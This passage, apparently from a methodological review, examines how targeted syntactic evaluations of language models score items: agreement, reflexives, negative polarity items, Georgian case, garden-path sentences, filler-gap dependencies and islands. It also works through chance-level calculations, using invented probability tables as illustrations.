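At first, the models almost always preferred "is" to "are". With other verbs they preferred the plural form, which is more frequent because it also follows "I", "you" and "to". Michaelov and Arnett counted "know" 131.0 million times and "knows" 11.1 million times in the models' training text. Next, the models began to match the verb to the noun just before it. For "is" and "are", accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects with no distractor or a plural one, and fell sharply on singular subjects with a plural distractor. The models improved on all the combinations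 only after that.

The average over all combinations showed little of this, since it barely rose while the models moved from one simple strategy to the next. A joint score on items like the farmer and the clerks would not have shown it either. A model that always prefers "is" gets one of the two pairs right, and a model that follows the nearest noun gets neither, but both fail the item. How often each inequality holds is therefore worth reporting alongside the joint score. Michaelov and Arnett call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only English agreement. Still, the early phases were broadly similar across verbs and model sizes, though less stable in the smallest models.

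Frequency doesn't explain every preference of this kind. In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) tested the Hindi rule that the subject of a transitive verb takes the particle "ne" if the verb is in the perfective, which presents an action as completed, but not if it is in the habitual ("The bull eats their carrot"). They wrote three suites with "ne" and three without it, and generated 1,000 pairs for each.

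Nearly all the models Kryvosheieva and Levy tested did significantly better than chance on all six suites. The exception was multilingual BERT, which preferred the habitual whether or not "ne" was present. It did significantly worse than chance on all three suites with "ne", but a test without those suites would have given it a good score. In a Hindi treebank they checked, perfective verbs were more common than habitual ones (641 to 515), so the model's preference doesn't seem to come from how often each form occurs.

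### Reading a failed item

These invented probabilities show how a model can fail an item even though the subject affects its choice of verb:

| Words before the verb | "knows" | "know" | Preferred form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the clerks | 0.020 | 0.012 | knows (right) |
| The farmers near the clerk | 0.018 | 0.015 | knows (wrong) |

The model passes one pair and fails the other, so its pair accuracy on this item is 50%. It fails the item under the joint criterion.

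But the subject does affect the model's preference. After the singular subject, "knows" is 1.67 times as probable as "know", an advantage of log₂(0.020/0.012), or 0.737 bits. After the plural subject, the advantage falls to log₂(0.018/0.015), or 0.263 bits. Changing the subject therefore shifts the model's preference by 0.474 bits in the right direction.

The joint criterion depends on which verb the model would choose. If this model wrote one of the two verbs after "The farmers near the clerk", it would write the wrong one 55% of the time (0.018 out of 0.033), which is a failure if the concern is the text a model produces. The shift shows whether the model responds to the subject's number at all, which matters more to someone studying what the model has learned. A model that gave each verb the same probability after every subject would have a shift of zero. It would also have a pair accuracy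 of 50% and fail the item, as the model in the table does, so only the shift distinguishes the two.

The shift probably understates the effect of the subject. When "farmer" becomes "farmers", the distractor also changes from "clerks" to "clerk", which shifts the verb preference in the opposite direction. If the subject alone caused a shift of 1.2 bits and the distractor an opposite shift of 0.73, the net shift would still be 0.47 bits. But a shift this small in a single item could easily come from the particular words used, so it means little unless it recurs across many items.

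The four sentences also don't show why the model prefers "knows" after the plural subject. It may prefer "knows" in general, or "clerk" may have attracted a singular verb. Adding "The farmers near the clerks know/\*knows" would help distinguish these explanations. If the model preferred "know" there, the singular distractor would be the likely cause of the error. Marvin and Linzen included all four combinations of noun number for this kind of reason, although sentences whose nouns match are easier and would raise the average score.

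### Two words or two contexts

The agreement criterion compares two words after the same context, but the same four probabilities can also be used to compare one word after two contexts. In the example, "knows" is more probable after the singular subject than after the plural one (0.020 against 0.018), and "know" is more probable after the plural subject than after the singular one (0.015 against 0.012). The item would therefore pass this second comparison, even though it failed the agreement criterion.

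Warstadt and colleagues call these the one-prefix and two-prefix methods. The formula for the softmax shows exactly what each method leaves in. The log probability of a word w after a context c has three parts:

log P(w | c) = s(w, c) + b(w) − log Z(c)

Here b(w) is the part of the word's score that is the same in every context, and it is high for frequent words. s(w, c) measures how well the word fits this context. Z(c) is the total that the softmax divides by so that the probabilities add up to 1, and it is large when many other words also fit.

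Comparing two words after one context cancels Z(c) but leaves the difference in b(w), so the more frequent word has an advantage. Comparing one word after two contexts cancels b(w) but leaves the difference in Z(c), so the context with fewer good alternatives has an advantage.

Hu and colleagues compare two words in their agreement suites, following earlier work, and one word in their reflexive suites. A reflexive item also has four sentences:

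| | "herself" | "themselves" |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | The author next to the senators hurt herself | \*The author next to the senators hurt themselves |
| Plural subject | \*The authors next to the senator hurt herself | The authors next to the senator hurt themselves |

The item passes if "herself" is more probable after the singular subject than the plural one, and "themselves" is more probable after the plural subject than the singular one. In the table, the agreement criterion compares the cells in each row, and the reflexive criterion compares the cells in each column.

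*A Closer Look at the Performance of Neural Language Models* (Hu, Chen and Levy, 2020) gives the reason for holding the pronoun fixed. A model could learn which subjects go with "herself" and still give it a lower probability than a more common pronoun. English reflexive pronouns differ greatly in frequency. In the Wikipedia text used to train one of their models, "himself" occurs about 17,000 times, "themselves" 10,000 times and "herself" 4,000 times. In a smaller corpus of about a million words, "themselves" occurs 114 times and "herself" 12. Marvin and Linzen compared different pronouns, and one of the networks they tested shows the pattern that this difference in frequency would produce. On sentences as simple as "The senators embarrassed themselves", it scored 100% with "himself" and "themselves" and 49% with "herself".

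One reason to treat reflexives and verbs differently is that English forces a choice between singular and plural verb forms. After "The farmers near the clerk", a present-tense sentence needs a verb, and the subject determines its form. Nothing forces the writer to use a reflexive after "The author next to the senators hurt", as Hu, Chen and Levy point out, so a model has fewer chances to learn which one would fit. Frequency alone doesn't justify treating them differently, since "know" is nearly twelve times as common as "knows".

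Holding the pronoun fixed has its own risk, because some contexts make every reflexive more likely. In this invented example, the right pronoun wins after each subject:

| Words before the pronoun | "herself" | "themselves" |
|---|---|---|
| The author next to the senators hurt | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| The authors next to the senator hurt | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The item still fails the reflexive criterion, because "themselves" is slightly more probable after the singular subject (0.006) than after the plural one (0.005). The two reflexives together have a probability of 0.014 after the singular subject and 0.006 after the plural one. So neither direction of comparison is always more lenient. Switching direction in a suite file only requires changing which condition names are paired in the formula.

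Hu, Chen and Levy reduced the differences between contexts by swapping the nouns. If "mother" is the subject and "girl" the distractor in one version of an item, another version has them the other way round. Each item compared the same pronoun in three sentences:

- The mother that the girl liked saw herself.
- The mother that the girls liked saw herself.
- \*The mothers that the girl liked saw herself.

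The model had to give "herself" a lower probability in the ungrammatical sentence than in either of the others. With the nouns from the earlier study, such as "banker" and "pilot", an LSTM scored 70% by this rule, compared with the 55% Marvin and Linzen had reported for reflexives across a relative clause. The improvement is larger than it looks, because guessing gives 33% under the new rule and 50% under the old one.

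The evidence for the new method is less consistent than that comparison suggests. When the researchers replaced the nouns with ones like "mother" and "girl", whose gender is part of their meaning, the same LSTM's score fell to 45%, while a larger LSTM's score rose from 41% to 68%. The choice of nouns affected the scores at least as much as the direction of comparison did.

Their rule also scores each pronoun separately and averages the results. A model that gave every reflexive a higher probability after a singular subject would therefore pass all the items with "himself" and "herself" and fail all those with "themselves". It would average 67% without having learned which pronoun goes with which subject. Nothing suggests that the LSTM did this, but its 70% average doesn't rule it out. The joint criterion in the later reflexive suites would fail such a model, because it requires "themselves"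 to pass along with the singular pronoun.

Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021), in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, scored the parts of these joint criteria separately for four models. The models did much worse when "herself" was the right pronoun than when "themselves" was, but showed no such gap between "himself" and "themselves". Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to a bias against "herself". That bias would cancel if the suite compared "herself" with itself in another context. However, their example, "The lawyer who the judges fear hurt herself/\*themselves", compares the two pronouns after the same subject, although they say they used the criteria of Hu and colleagues. It is therefore worth checking which conditions a suite's formula compares before reusing the suite.

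### "Any" with a misplaced "no"

The suites for "any" and "ever" also hold the critical word fixed, but they need three inequalities. Each item has a "no" at the front of the sentence, inside the relative clause, in both places or in neither. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Position of "no" | Sentence | Probability of "any" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | \*The managers that respected the guard have had any luck | 0.001 |
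| Front only | No managers that respected the guard have had any luck | 0.002 |
| Clause only | \*The managers that respected no guard have had any luck | 0.003 |
| Both | No managers that respected no guard have had any luck | 0.006 |

Hu and colleagues count the item as passed only if "any" is more probable in all three of these comparisons:

- with "no" at the front only than with no negation at all
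- with "no" in both places than with "no" in the clause only
- with "no" at the front only than with "no" in the clause only

In the table's imaginary model, a "no" at the front doubles the probability of "any", and a "no" in the clause, which is nearer to "any", triples it. The model therefore passes the comparison with the sentence that has no negation (0.002 against 0.001) and the one in which both sentences have a misplaced "no" (0.006 against 0.003). It fails only when each sentence has exactly one "no" and its position determines which sentence is grammatical (0.002 against 0.003).

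A model can meet the criterion even if it finds "any" more probable with a misplaced "no" in the clause than with no negation, as long as "no" at the front raises the probability more. Both of the first two sentences are ungrammatical, but allowing a difference between them seems reasonable because a misplaced "no" can also make an unlicensed "any" or "ever" easier for people to read.

Models also have the most trouble with the comparison by position. Wilcox and colleagues found that their four models did much worse on it than people, who did about as well on it as on the other two comparisons. The study scored people by reading time, counting them as right when they read the critical words faster in the grammatical sentence. A single score for the whole criterion wouldn't show which comparison caused a model's failures.

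When Marvin and Linzen tested the same contrast by comparing whole sentences, the other words affected the result, as they had with "no students" and "most students". Their n-gram model scored 60% on pairs such as "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "\*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous", apparently because "that the" is more common than "that no".

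### One form against two rivals

Many languages have more than two forms to choose from. In Georgian, the subject's ending changes with the tense. "Child" is "bavshvi" (nominative) in "The child draws a picture", "bavshvma" (ergative) in "The child drew a picture" and "bavshvs" (dative) when the speaker infers that the child has drawn one.

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) presents 370 tests of these three cases, built mostly from treebank sentences. Each test has one sentence and three forms of a noun, and the model passes if it gives the right form a higher probability than each of the other two. The tests form seven sets, which cover subjects and objects in different tenses.

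Requiring the correct form to outrank two incorrect forms catches errors that a single pair can miss. Suppose a model always ranks the nominative above the dative and the dative above the ergative. When the dative is correct, the model would pass a test against the ergative alone, but it fails the three-way test because it ranks the nominative above the dative.

The average scores of five models that use the words on both sides of the noun come close to that ranking:

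| Right case | Accuracy | Occurrences in the treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative | 88.6% | 11,438 |
| Dative | 48.8% | 10,034 |
| Ergative | 24.4% | 475 |

On the ergative, the models scored below the 33% that guessing would give. They chose the nominative in 83% of failures where the dative was right and 74% of those where the ergative was. Gallagher and Heyer link the results to how common each case is. Frequency fits the ergative result well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the dative is nearly as common as the nominative in the treebank and its score is 40 points lower.

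A larger model, at least, can learn the rule. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, adapted to Georgian, chose the ergative correctly in 84% of tests. Gallagher and Heyer had to compare whole sentences because the model processes text from left to right and the Georgian verb often follows the noun whose case it determines.

Comparing three forms of a word in the same sentence doesn't protect a test against a bias towards one of them. The nominative is right in 220 of the 370 tests, so a model that always chose it would score 59% overall. The bias shows up only when the results are separated by case, because the ergative and nominative tests use sentences with different words. A full counterpart of the English agreement design would put the same subject and verb into all three tenses, with three forms of the subject in each, for nine sentences per item. A model would pass only by choosing a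 different form in each tense.

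## Testing for an interaction between two factors

The agreement criterion depends only on which verb form is more probable after each subject. Other grammatical predictions concern the size of an effect. For instance, adding two words to a sentence should make the next verb far easier to predict in one context but hardly any easier in another. To test this, researchers measure how much the added words change the verb's predictability in each context, and they call the difference between these two effects an interaction.

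### A verb that misleads the reader

"The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" is hard to read because "kicked" looks like the main verb until "found" appears. If a language model also treats "kicked" as the main verb, "found" should have a high surprisal. But a high surprisal alone is weak evidence of this misreading, because "found" could be improbable there for many other reasons.

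Hu and colleagues therefore remove the ambiguity in two ways. Adding "who was" before "kicked" shows that it isn't the main verb. So does replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", which can't be a past tense (that would be "forgot"). Crossing the two changes gives four conditions. Here are invented surprisals for "found" in two imaginary models:

| Words before "found" | Model that passes | Model that fails |
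|---|---|---|
| The child kicked in the chaos | 14 bits | 14 bits |
| The child who was kicked in the chaos | 7 bits | 10 bits |
| The child forgotten in the chaos | 9 bits | 11 bits |
| The child who was forgotten in the chaos | 6 bits | 6 bits |

An item passes if three inequalities hold, where S is the surprisal of "found" in each condition:

S(kicked) > S(who was kicked)

S(kicked) > S(forgotten)

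S(kicked) − S(who was kicked) > S(forgotten) − S(who was forgotten)

Both models satisfy the first two inequalities. In the passing model, "who was" lowers the surprisal of "found" by 7 bits after "kicked" and 3 bits after "forgotten", so the model also satisfies the third. In the failing model, the reductions are 4 bits after "kicked" and 5 bits after "forgotten", even though "forgotten" is unambiguous. Perhaps "who was" makes a later main verb more likely in general, and "forgotten" makes "found" more likely for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Those two effects would satisfy the first two inequalities even in a model that never treated "kicked" as the main verb.

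The third inequality can also be rearranged so that each side compares the two verbs: S(kicked) − S(forgotten) > S(who was kicked) − S(who was forgotten). Hu and colleagues state the same criterion in one form in their main text and in the other in their appendix, with the labels of two sentences swapped.

The result depends on using surprisal rather than probability. The first two inequalities give the same result with either measure, because the less probable word always has the higher surprisal, but the third may not. In the passing model, "who was" makes "found" 128 times as probable after "kicked" and only 8 times as probable after "forgotten". But the probability rises by less after "kicked" (from 1/16,384 to 1/128, or about 0.008) than after "forgotten" (from 1/512 to 1/64, or about 0.014), so this model would fail if the test subtracted probabilities. One reason to prefer surprisal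 is that people's reading times rise roughly in proportion to it.

Hu and colleagues apply the same three-part rule to "As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm", in which readers first take "the waters" to be the object of "crossed". Adding a comma after "crossed" prevents this misreading, as does replacing "crossed" with a verb that takes no object, such as "drifted". Another version of the suite keeps "crossed" and gives it a different object ("As the ship crossed the sea the waters remained blue and calm"). This avoids comparing two verbs that differ in frequency and meaning, but it adds words.

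### Fillers and gaps

In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", English speakers understand "what" as the object of "devoured", and the usual place for an object is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. Each needs the other, as the four sentences of Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, show:

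| | Object present | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | \*I know that the lion devoured at sunrise |
| Filler | \*I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise |

A model that has learned the dependency should show two effects. When the object is present, changing "that" to "what" should raise surprisal, because "what" creates an expectation of a gap. When the object is missing, the same change should lower surprisal, because "what" explains why it is missing. Wilcox and colleagues combine the two effects in a single number, the licensing interaction:

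[S(what, object) − S(that, object)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)]

The second bracket should be negative, so subtracting it adds its size to the first.

Measuring the interaction at a single word position removes both biases described in the previous section, towards frequent words and towards contexts with few good alternatives, and leaves only the fit between words and contexts.

Wilcox and colleagues measured surprisal at the word after the gap and over the rest of the clause. They included the longer stretch because "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" can still become grammatical if the next word is "with". The evidence that the sentence is ungrammatical therefore builds up gradually and may not show at any one word.

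They tested two LSTMs, a large one from Google and a smaller one trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. Both showed a clear licensing interaction whether the gap was a subject, an object or the noun after a preposition. A 5-gram model's interaction was exactly zero. Putting up to 12 extra words between filler and gap had little effect on either LSTM. In those tests, 86.4% of the individual measurements were positive. The rest, about one in seven, were zero or negative, even though the average effect was strong.

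The LSTMs also predicted only one gap per filler. In "\*I know what devoured at sunrise", which lacks both a subject and an object, the licensing interaction at the second gap was much smaller than in the sentence with one gap.

Wilcox and colleagues then looked at islands, the parts of a sentence that a filler can't connect to. They added a third factor, whether the gap is inside an island, and tested whether the licensing interaction shrinks when it is.

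| Where the gap is | Example | Did the interaction shrink? |
|---|---|---|
| In a clause with "whether" | \*I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party | Clearly in the Google model, less clearly in the other |
| In a clause that gives the time | \*I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the shelf | In both models |
| In a relative clause | \*I know who the family bought the painting that depicted last year | In seven of eight comparisons |
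| In a phrase inside the subject | \*I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction | Not in the way the rule predicts |

On the last type, the Google model treated the phrase as an ordinary place for a gap. The Wikipedia model had a smaller interaction there, but it also had a smaller interaction in the acceptable sentence "I know who the family bought the painting by last year".

Wilcox and colleagues counted any significant reduction in the interaction as evidence that a model had learned the island. A stricter standard would require the interaction to fall to zero, meaning that "what" no longer affects the expectation of a gap. They chose the weaker standard because people don't always completely reject gaps in islands either.

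### One sum or two inequalities

Hu and colleagues later turned the same four sentences into test suites but replaced the sum with two separate requirements. "What" has to make the object more surprising, and it also has to make the words after a gap less surprising. These invented figures show why it matters:

| Surprisal of | After "that" | After "what", balanced model | After "what", lopsided model |
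|---|---|---|---|
| "a gazelle" | 9 bits | 12 bits | 8 bits |
| "at sunrise" | 12 bits | 9 bits | 5 bits |

Both models have a licensing interaction of 6 bits. In the balanced model, each effect contributes 3 bits. In the lopsided model, "what" makes the gap 7 bits less surprising, but it also makes "a gazelle" 1 bit less surprising when it should make it more surprising. The lopsided model has learned that a gap needs a filler but not that a filler needs a gap. It fails the two-part rule because a large effect on one side can't make up for a missing effect on the other.

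If the surprisals come from the same words, every item that passes the two-part rule also has a positive licensing interaction. In the garden-path suites, however, the interaction doesn't follow from the other two inequalities.

The two-part rule doesn't account for the size of the effects, so a model passes even if "what" shifts each surprisal by only a hundredth of a bit. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, avoid accuracy scores because they don't want to credit a model that gives the right continuation a probability of 0.5001 and the wrong one 0.4999. Instead, they define one effect for sentences with a gap and another for sentences without one, and test how large the differences are. Reporting the size of each effect separately would expose both the lopsided model and one with negligible effects, and it requires no extra data.

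For pseudo-clefts, Hu and colleagues chose a sum over two inequalities. After "What the worker did was", a verb phrase such as "board the plane" should follow, and after "What the worker repaired was", a noun phrase such as "the plane". Suppose a model assigns these surprisals:

| | "board the plane" | "the plane" |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker did was | 14 bits | 9 bits |
| What the worker repaired was | 22 bits | 10 bits |

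A strict rule would require each phrase to be more surprising after the wrong opening. "Board the plane" meets this rule (22 bits against 14), but "the plane" doesn't (9 against 10). Hu and colleagues instead require the total for the two mismatched cases to exceed the total for the two matched ones. The item passes under their rule, with 31 bits against 24.

They relaxed the rule because "What the worker did was the plane" has the second reading mentioned earlier, in which "did" means "fixed". A model that assigns low surprisal to "the plane" there may accurately reflect how people talk. Hu and colleagues seem to have been unsure about such sentences, since their main text puts an asterisk on "What he did after coming in from the rain was a hot meal", while their appendix gives the sentence about the plane only a question mark.

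The drawback is that a model can now pass on its verb phrase results alone. Dropping the doubtful noun phrases would be worse, though, because "repaired" might make any continuation more surprising than "did" does, and the noun phrases are needed to subtract that general effect.

### Parasitic gaps and the poverty of the stimulus

Many linguists argue that children know more about grammar than they could learn from the language they hear, and that some of that knowledge must therefore be innate. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Islands are one of its main examples, because children hear few sentences that bear on them and hardly anyone tells a child which sentences are impossible.

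Wilcox, Futrell and Levy used language models to argue that children don't need innate knowledge of islands. Their LSTMs and Transformers were general-purpose learners with no obvious built-in bias towards human grammar, yet they learned the filler-gap dependency and most of the island constraints from text.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that knowing islands includes knowing the exceptions. They tested two. In the first, a gap inside a subject becomes acceptable if there is another gap later:

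- \*I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.

The good sentence means that John's talking to a certain person will annoy that same person. Linguists call the gap after "talking to" a parasitic gap, because it depends on the gap after "annoy". The other exception is across-the-board movement, in which a gap in one half of a coordination requires a gap in the other half:

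- \*I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon.

Lan and colleagues used two criteria. The first is a direct preference: after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", the model must find "soon" more probable than "you". The second is a difference in differences: "who" must strengthen the model's preference for "soon", whichever word it prefers overall. These invented surprisals fail the first criterion and pass the second:

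| Words before the critical word | "soon" | "you" | Advantage of "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who John's talking to is going to annoy | 12 bits | 5 bits | −7 bits |
| I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy | 15 bits | 4 bits | −11 bits |

The model gives "you" the higher probability both times, perhaps because "annoy you" is a common phrase. But the difference is 4 bits smaller after "who", as it should be.

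Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and tested seven models. Two were trained on 8.6 million words of speech to children, equivalent to about 10 months of a child's experience, and two on 90 million words of Wikipedia, equivalent to about 8 years. The others were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J, whose training text is equivalent to between 730 and 36,540 years.

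Nearly all of the models did badly when scored by direct preference. GPT-3 was the best by far, with 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. None of the others exceeded 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second. Six of the seven models improved when scored by the difference in differences, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J reached convincingly high scores. Lan and colleagues concluded that training on roughly as much language as a child encounters had not taught these models the exceptions, so the models could not be used to refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

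A failure could still be the network's fault and not the text's. To find out, they added 200 simple template-generated sentences to the Wikipedia text and trained one of the models, a Transformer, again:

| Transformer trained on Wikipedia | Direct preference | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, original text | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Parasitic gaps, enriched text | 5.3% | 65.5% |
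| Across-the-board, original text | 13.7% | 56.7% |
| Across-the-board, enriched text | 35.8% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues took the improvement as tentative evidence that the original text had too few examples, since the same network could do much better with text that had more.

This argument depends on the choice of criterion. The retrained network has almost mastered across-the-board movement by the difference in differences, but by direct preference it still chooses the wrong word in nearly two thirds of cases. Someone who trusted direct preference could as easily blame the network. The objection to Wilcox, Futrell and Levy depends less on the criterion, at least for parasitic gaps, because the smaller models scored poorly by both measures.

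The difference in differences is a fairer measure than direct preference of whether a model has learned the dependency. "Annoy soon" and "annoy you soon" express different messages, so direct preference also reflects how often people say each one. But as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, a model could pass the difference-in-differences test simply by making "soon" more likely and "you" less likely anywhere after "who", which wouldn't require knowing anything about islands.

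A model that ignored the filler would score around 50%, well above 14.4%, so in most sets "who" must have made a gap after "annoy" less likely. Perhaps the network treated the gap after "talking to" as having used up the filler. If so, it had overgeneralised the one-gap-per-filler pattern that Wilcox and colleagues (2018) counted among the LSTMs' successes.

Some of the test sentences may also be unfair tests of the models. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" has a second reading, roughly "I know that the person John is talking to is going to annoy you soon". This reading is possible, though many speakers would find it awkward, and it requires "you". Neither criterion controls for this, because the sentences with "that" don't have the second reading. The second reading can't explain every failure, since the templates also include subjects that rule it out, such as "John's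 attempt to call".

The retraining experiment added only 200 sentences to the roughly 3 million in this version of Wikipedia, or 25 for each of the 8 years of experience that the text represents. If so few examples help this much, the argument depends on whether children hear even that many, a conclusion that neither side draws. Searching recorded speech to children would be a more direct way to find out than training another network.

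A later paper, *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), reports that GPT-4 judged parasitic gaps almost perfectly in English and did well in Norwegian. This shows that a model can learn the construction, but GPT-4 was trained on far more words than any child encounters, so the result doesn't answer Lan and colleagues' main point.

Models trained on less text may not learn even ordinary islands. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn islands with question words and islands in adverbial clauses. The 2018 study had found evidence of both in an LSTM trained on 90 million words. Chang and colleagues used different models and a stricter evaluation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

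### One dependency or several

Most theories of grammar treat the gap after "what" as one case of a more general kind of gap, which English also has in clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today"), topicalization ("These snacks, Mary bought today") and tough-movement ("These snacks are tough to buy here"). All of these constructions are subject to the same island constraints. A model could pass a test for each construction by learning each one separately, and testing for an interaction within one construction would not reveal this.

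Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested for a shared rule by adding training examples of one construction and measuring the effect on the others. They retrained the Wikipedia LSTM with 864 extra cleft sentences, half of them with a gap. Its handling of islands in clefts improved, but it still didn't learn topicalization, and it got worse at islands in tough-movement. When they added topicalization sentences instead, the LSTM learned that a filler makes a gap less surprising but, like the lopsided model above, didn't learn that a filler makes an object more surprising.

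They concluded that the network learns constructions piecemeal, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The original LSTM already handled simple sentences with embedded questions, clefts and tough-movement, so among simple sentences, only topicalization could have shown a benefit from the clefts. And the network failed to learn topicalization even from 864 direct examples.

Howitt and colleagues' criticism of the licensing interaction is more convincing. For clefts, the original LSTM passed the usual statistical test for islands, which requires the interaction between filler and gap to shrink inside an island. But when they analyzed sentences with a gap and sentences with an object separately, only those with a gap showed the right pattern. In sentences with an object, the filler had just as large an effect inside islands as outside them, so the model had passed only because of the sentences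 with a gap.

Other researchers look for a shared rule inside the model. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, start from pairs such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first could end there, so a full stop is likely, while the second still needs an object such as "him". The two sentences produce different hidden states in the model. A search procedure finds a direction **a** in the space of hidden states that carries the relevant difference. The researchers then change the hidden state of the sentence with "that" along this direction only:

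**h**(new) = **h**(that) + [**a** · **h**(who) − **a** · **h**(that)] **a**

If the change makes the model predict a full stop instead of "him", the direction has a causal effect on whether the model predicts a gap. The score is the shift in the log odds of the two continuations, which is again a difference between two differences.

To test for a shared rule, Boguraev and colleagues found a direction using some constructions and applied it to others. In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, directions transferred across seven filler-gap constructions, but transfer to two control tasks was much weaker. One control was subject-verb agreement. In the other, the verb alone determined whether an object had to follow, as it must after "liked" but not after "ran". The weaker transfer to this second control means the directions weren't just signals to end the sentence.

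The sharing was only partial. Directions transferred better when both constructions involved people ("who") or both involved things ("what"), although the distinction between people and things is irrelevant to the rule in most theories. They transferred poorly from simple sentences to parts of sentences with an extra embedded clause. The Pythia models are also much larger than Howitt and colleagues' LSTM and were trained on far more text, so both studies' conclusions could be correct for the models they tested.

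Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment with a small Transformer trained on 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12. They used two constructions, and these are the average scores after all 100 million words:

| Construction used to find the direction | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
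| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Directions worked best within their own construction but clearly transferred to the other. Topicalization, the rare construction, helped questions, the frequent one, more than questions helped topicalization. Desai and Nair had expected the opposite.

They regard scores above 8 as strong, and such scores appeared only after about 50 million words. At 10 million words, which corresponds to the input of a child between 2 and 5, the scores were around 3. Children seem to be sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by 18 months, so Desai and Nair conclude that human learners need biases specific to language. This argument depends heavily on the cutoff, because a score of 3 already means a 20-fold change in the odds if the logarithms are natural. The two also caution that punctuation may have affected the results, since the model had to predict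 question marks and full stops.

A yes-or-no verdict is least suitable where grammaticality is a matter of degree. The rule behind across-the-board movement forbids a gap in only one half of a coordination. People tend to reject "I know what she hates art and loves", but they accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which breaks the same rule. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, computed the licensing interaction for 33 such verb phrases in 25 models and compared it with people's ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. Many of the more acceptable phrases begin with a verb that has no object, like "looked down", so this difference alone could account for part of the correlations.

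In three of the models, Boguraev and Mahowald also found the direction that signals a gap in ordinary embedded questions and applied it to the coordinated phrases. The effect was larger in phrases with a larger licensing interaction. The models seem to use the same mechanism in both kinds of sentence, with coordination blocking it to varying degrees. Scoring the interaction as pass or fail, with the cutoff at zero, would have discarded most of this variation.

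## Chance levels, sampling error and how strict a criterion is

A suite's score is the percentage of items a model passes, and a criterion's chance level is the percentage it would pass by guessing. A score of 60% is close to guessing if the chance level is 50%, but far above it if the chance level is 20%. Hu and colleagues calculate the chance level by assuming that the probabilities in an item fall in a random order and counting the orders that meet the criterion.

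### Counting the orders

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank four different values. If all are equally likely, a criterion's chance level is the share of rankings that meet it. A single comparison, such as "A is above B", holds in 12 rankings, or 50%. The agreement criterion requires two comparisons that share no values, and both hold in 6 rankings, or 25%, which equals ½ × ½.

Multiplying the chance levels of individual comparisons gives the wrong result when the comparisons share a value. In Gallagher and Heyer's Georgian tests, the correct noun form has to score higher than two other forms. It scores highest in a third of all orders, not the quarter that multiplication would give, because a form that scores higher than one alternative is more likely to score higher than the other.

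The rule for "any" and "ever" compares the four positions of "no": front only must beat neither, both must beat clause only, and front only must beat clause only. The first two comparisons share no value, so six orders satisfy them:

| Most probable | Second | Third | Least probable | Third comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front only | Both | Clause only | Neither | Holds |
| Front only | Both | Neither | Clause only | Holds |
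| Front only | Neither | Both | Clause only | Holds |
| Both | Front only | Clause only | Neither | Holds |
| Both | Front only | Neither | Clause only | Holds |
| Both | Clause only | Front only | Neither | Fails |

Five of the 24 possible orders pass, so chance is 20.8%. Hu and colleagues give 5/32, or 15.6%, in both the preprint and the published version. No count of passing orders can give that figure, because 5/32 of 24 is 3.75, which is not a whole number.

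The third comparison rules out only one more ordering of the sentences, which lowers the chance level by four percentage points. But that is the ordering produced by the imaginary model from the section on four-sentence scoring, for which a nearby "no" mattered more than a correctly placed one. A criterion's strictness therefore depends on which wrong strategies it catches as well as on how often a random guess passes.

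The first two parts of the garden-path rule require "found" to be more surprising after "kicked" than after "who was kicked" or "forgotten". That makes "kicked" the highest of three values, which happens in 8 of the 24 orders. The third part can be written as a comparison of sums:

S(kicked) + S(who was forgotten) > S(who was kicked) + S(forgotten)

In the next table, "the others" are "who was kicked" and "forgotten", in either order.

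| Order of surprisal, highest first | Number of orders | Third part |
|---|---|---|
| who was forgotten, kicked, the others | 2 | Always holds |
| kicked, who was forgotten, the others | 2 | Always holds |
| kicked, one of the others, who was forgotten, the remaining one | 2 | Always holds |
| kicked, the others, who was forgotten | 2 | Depends on the gaps |

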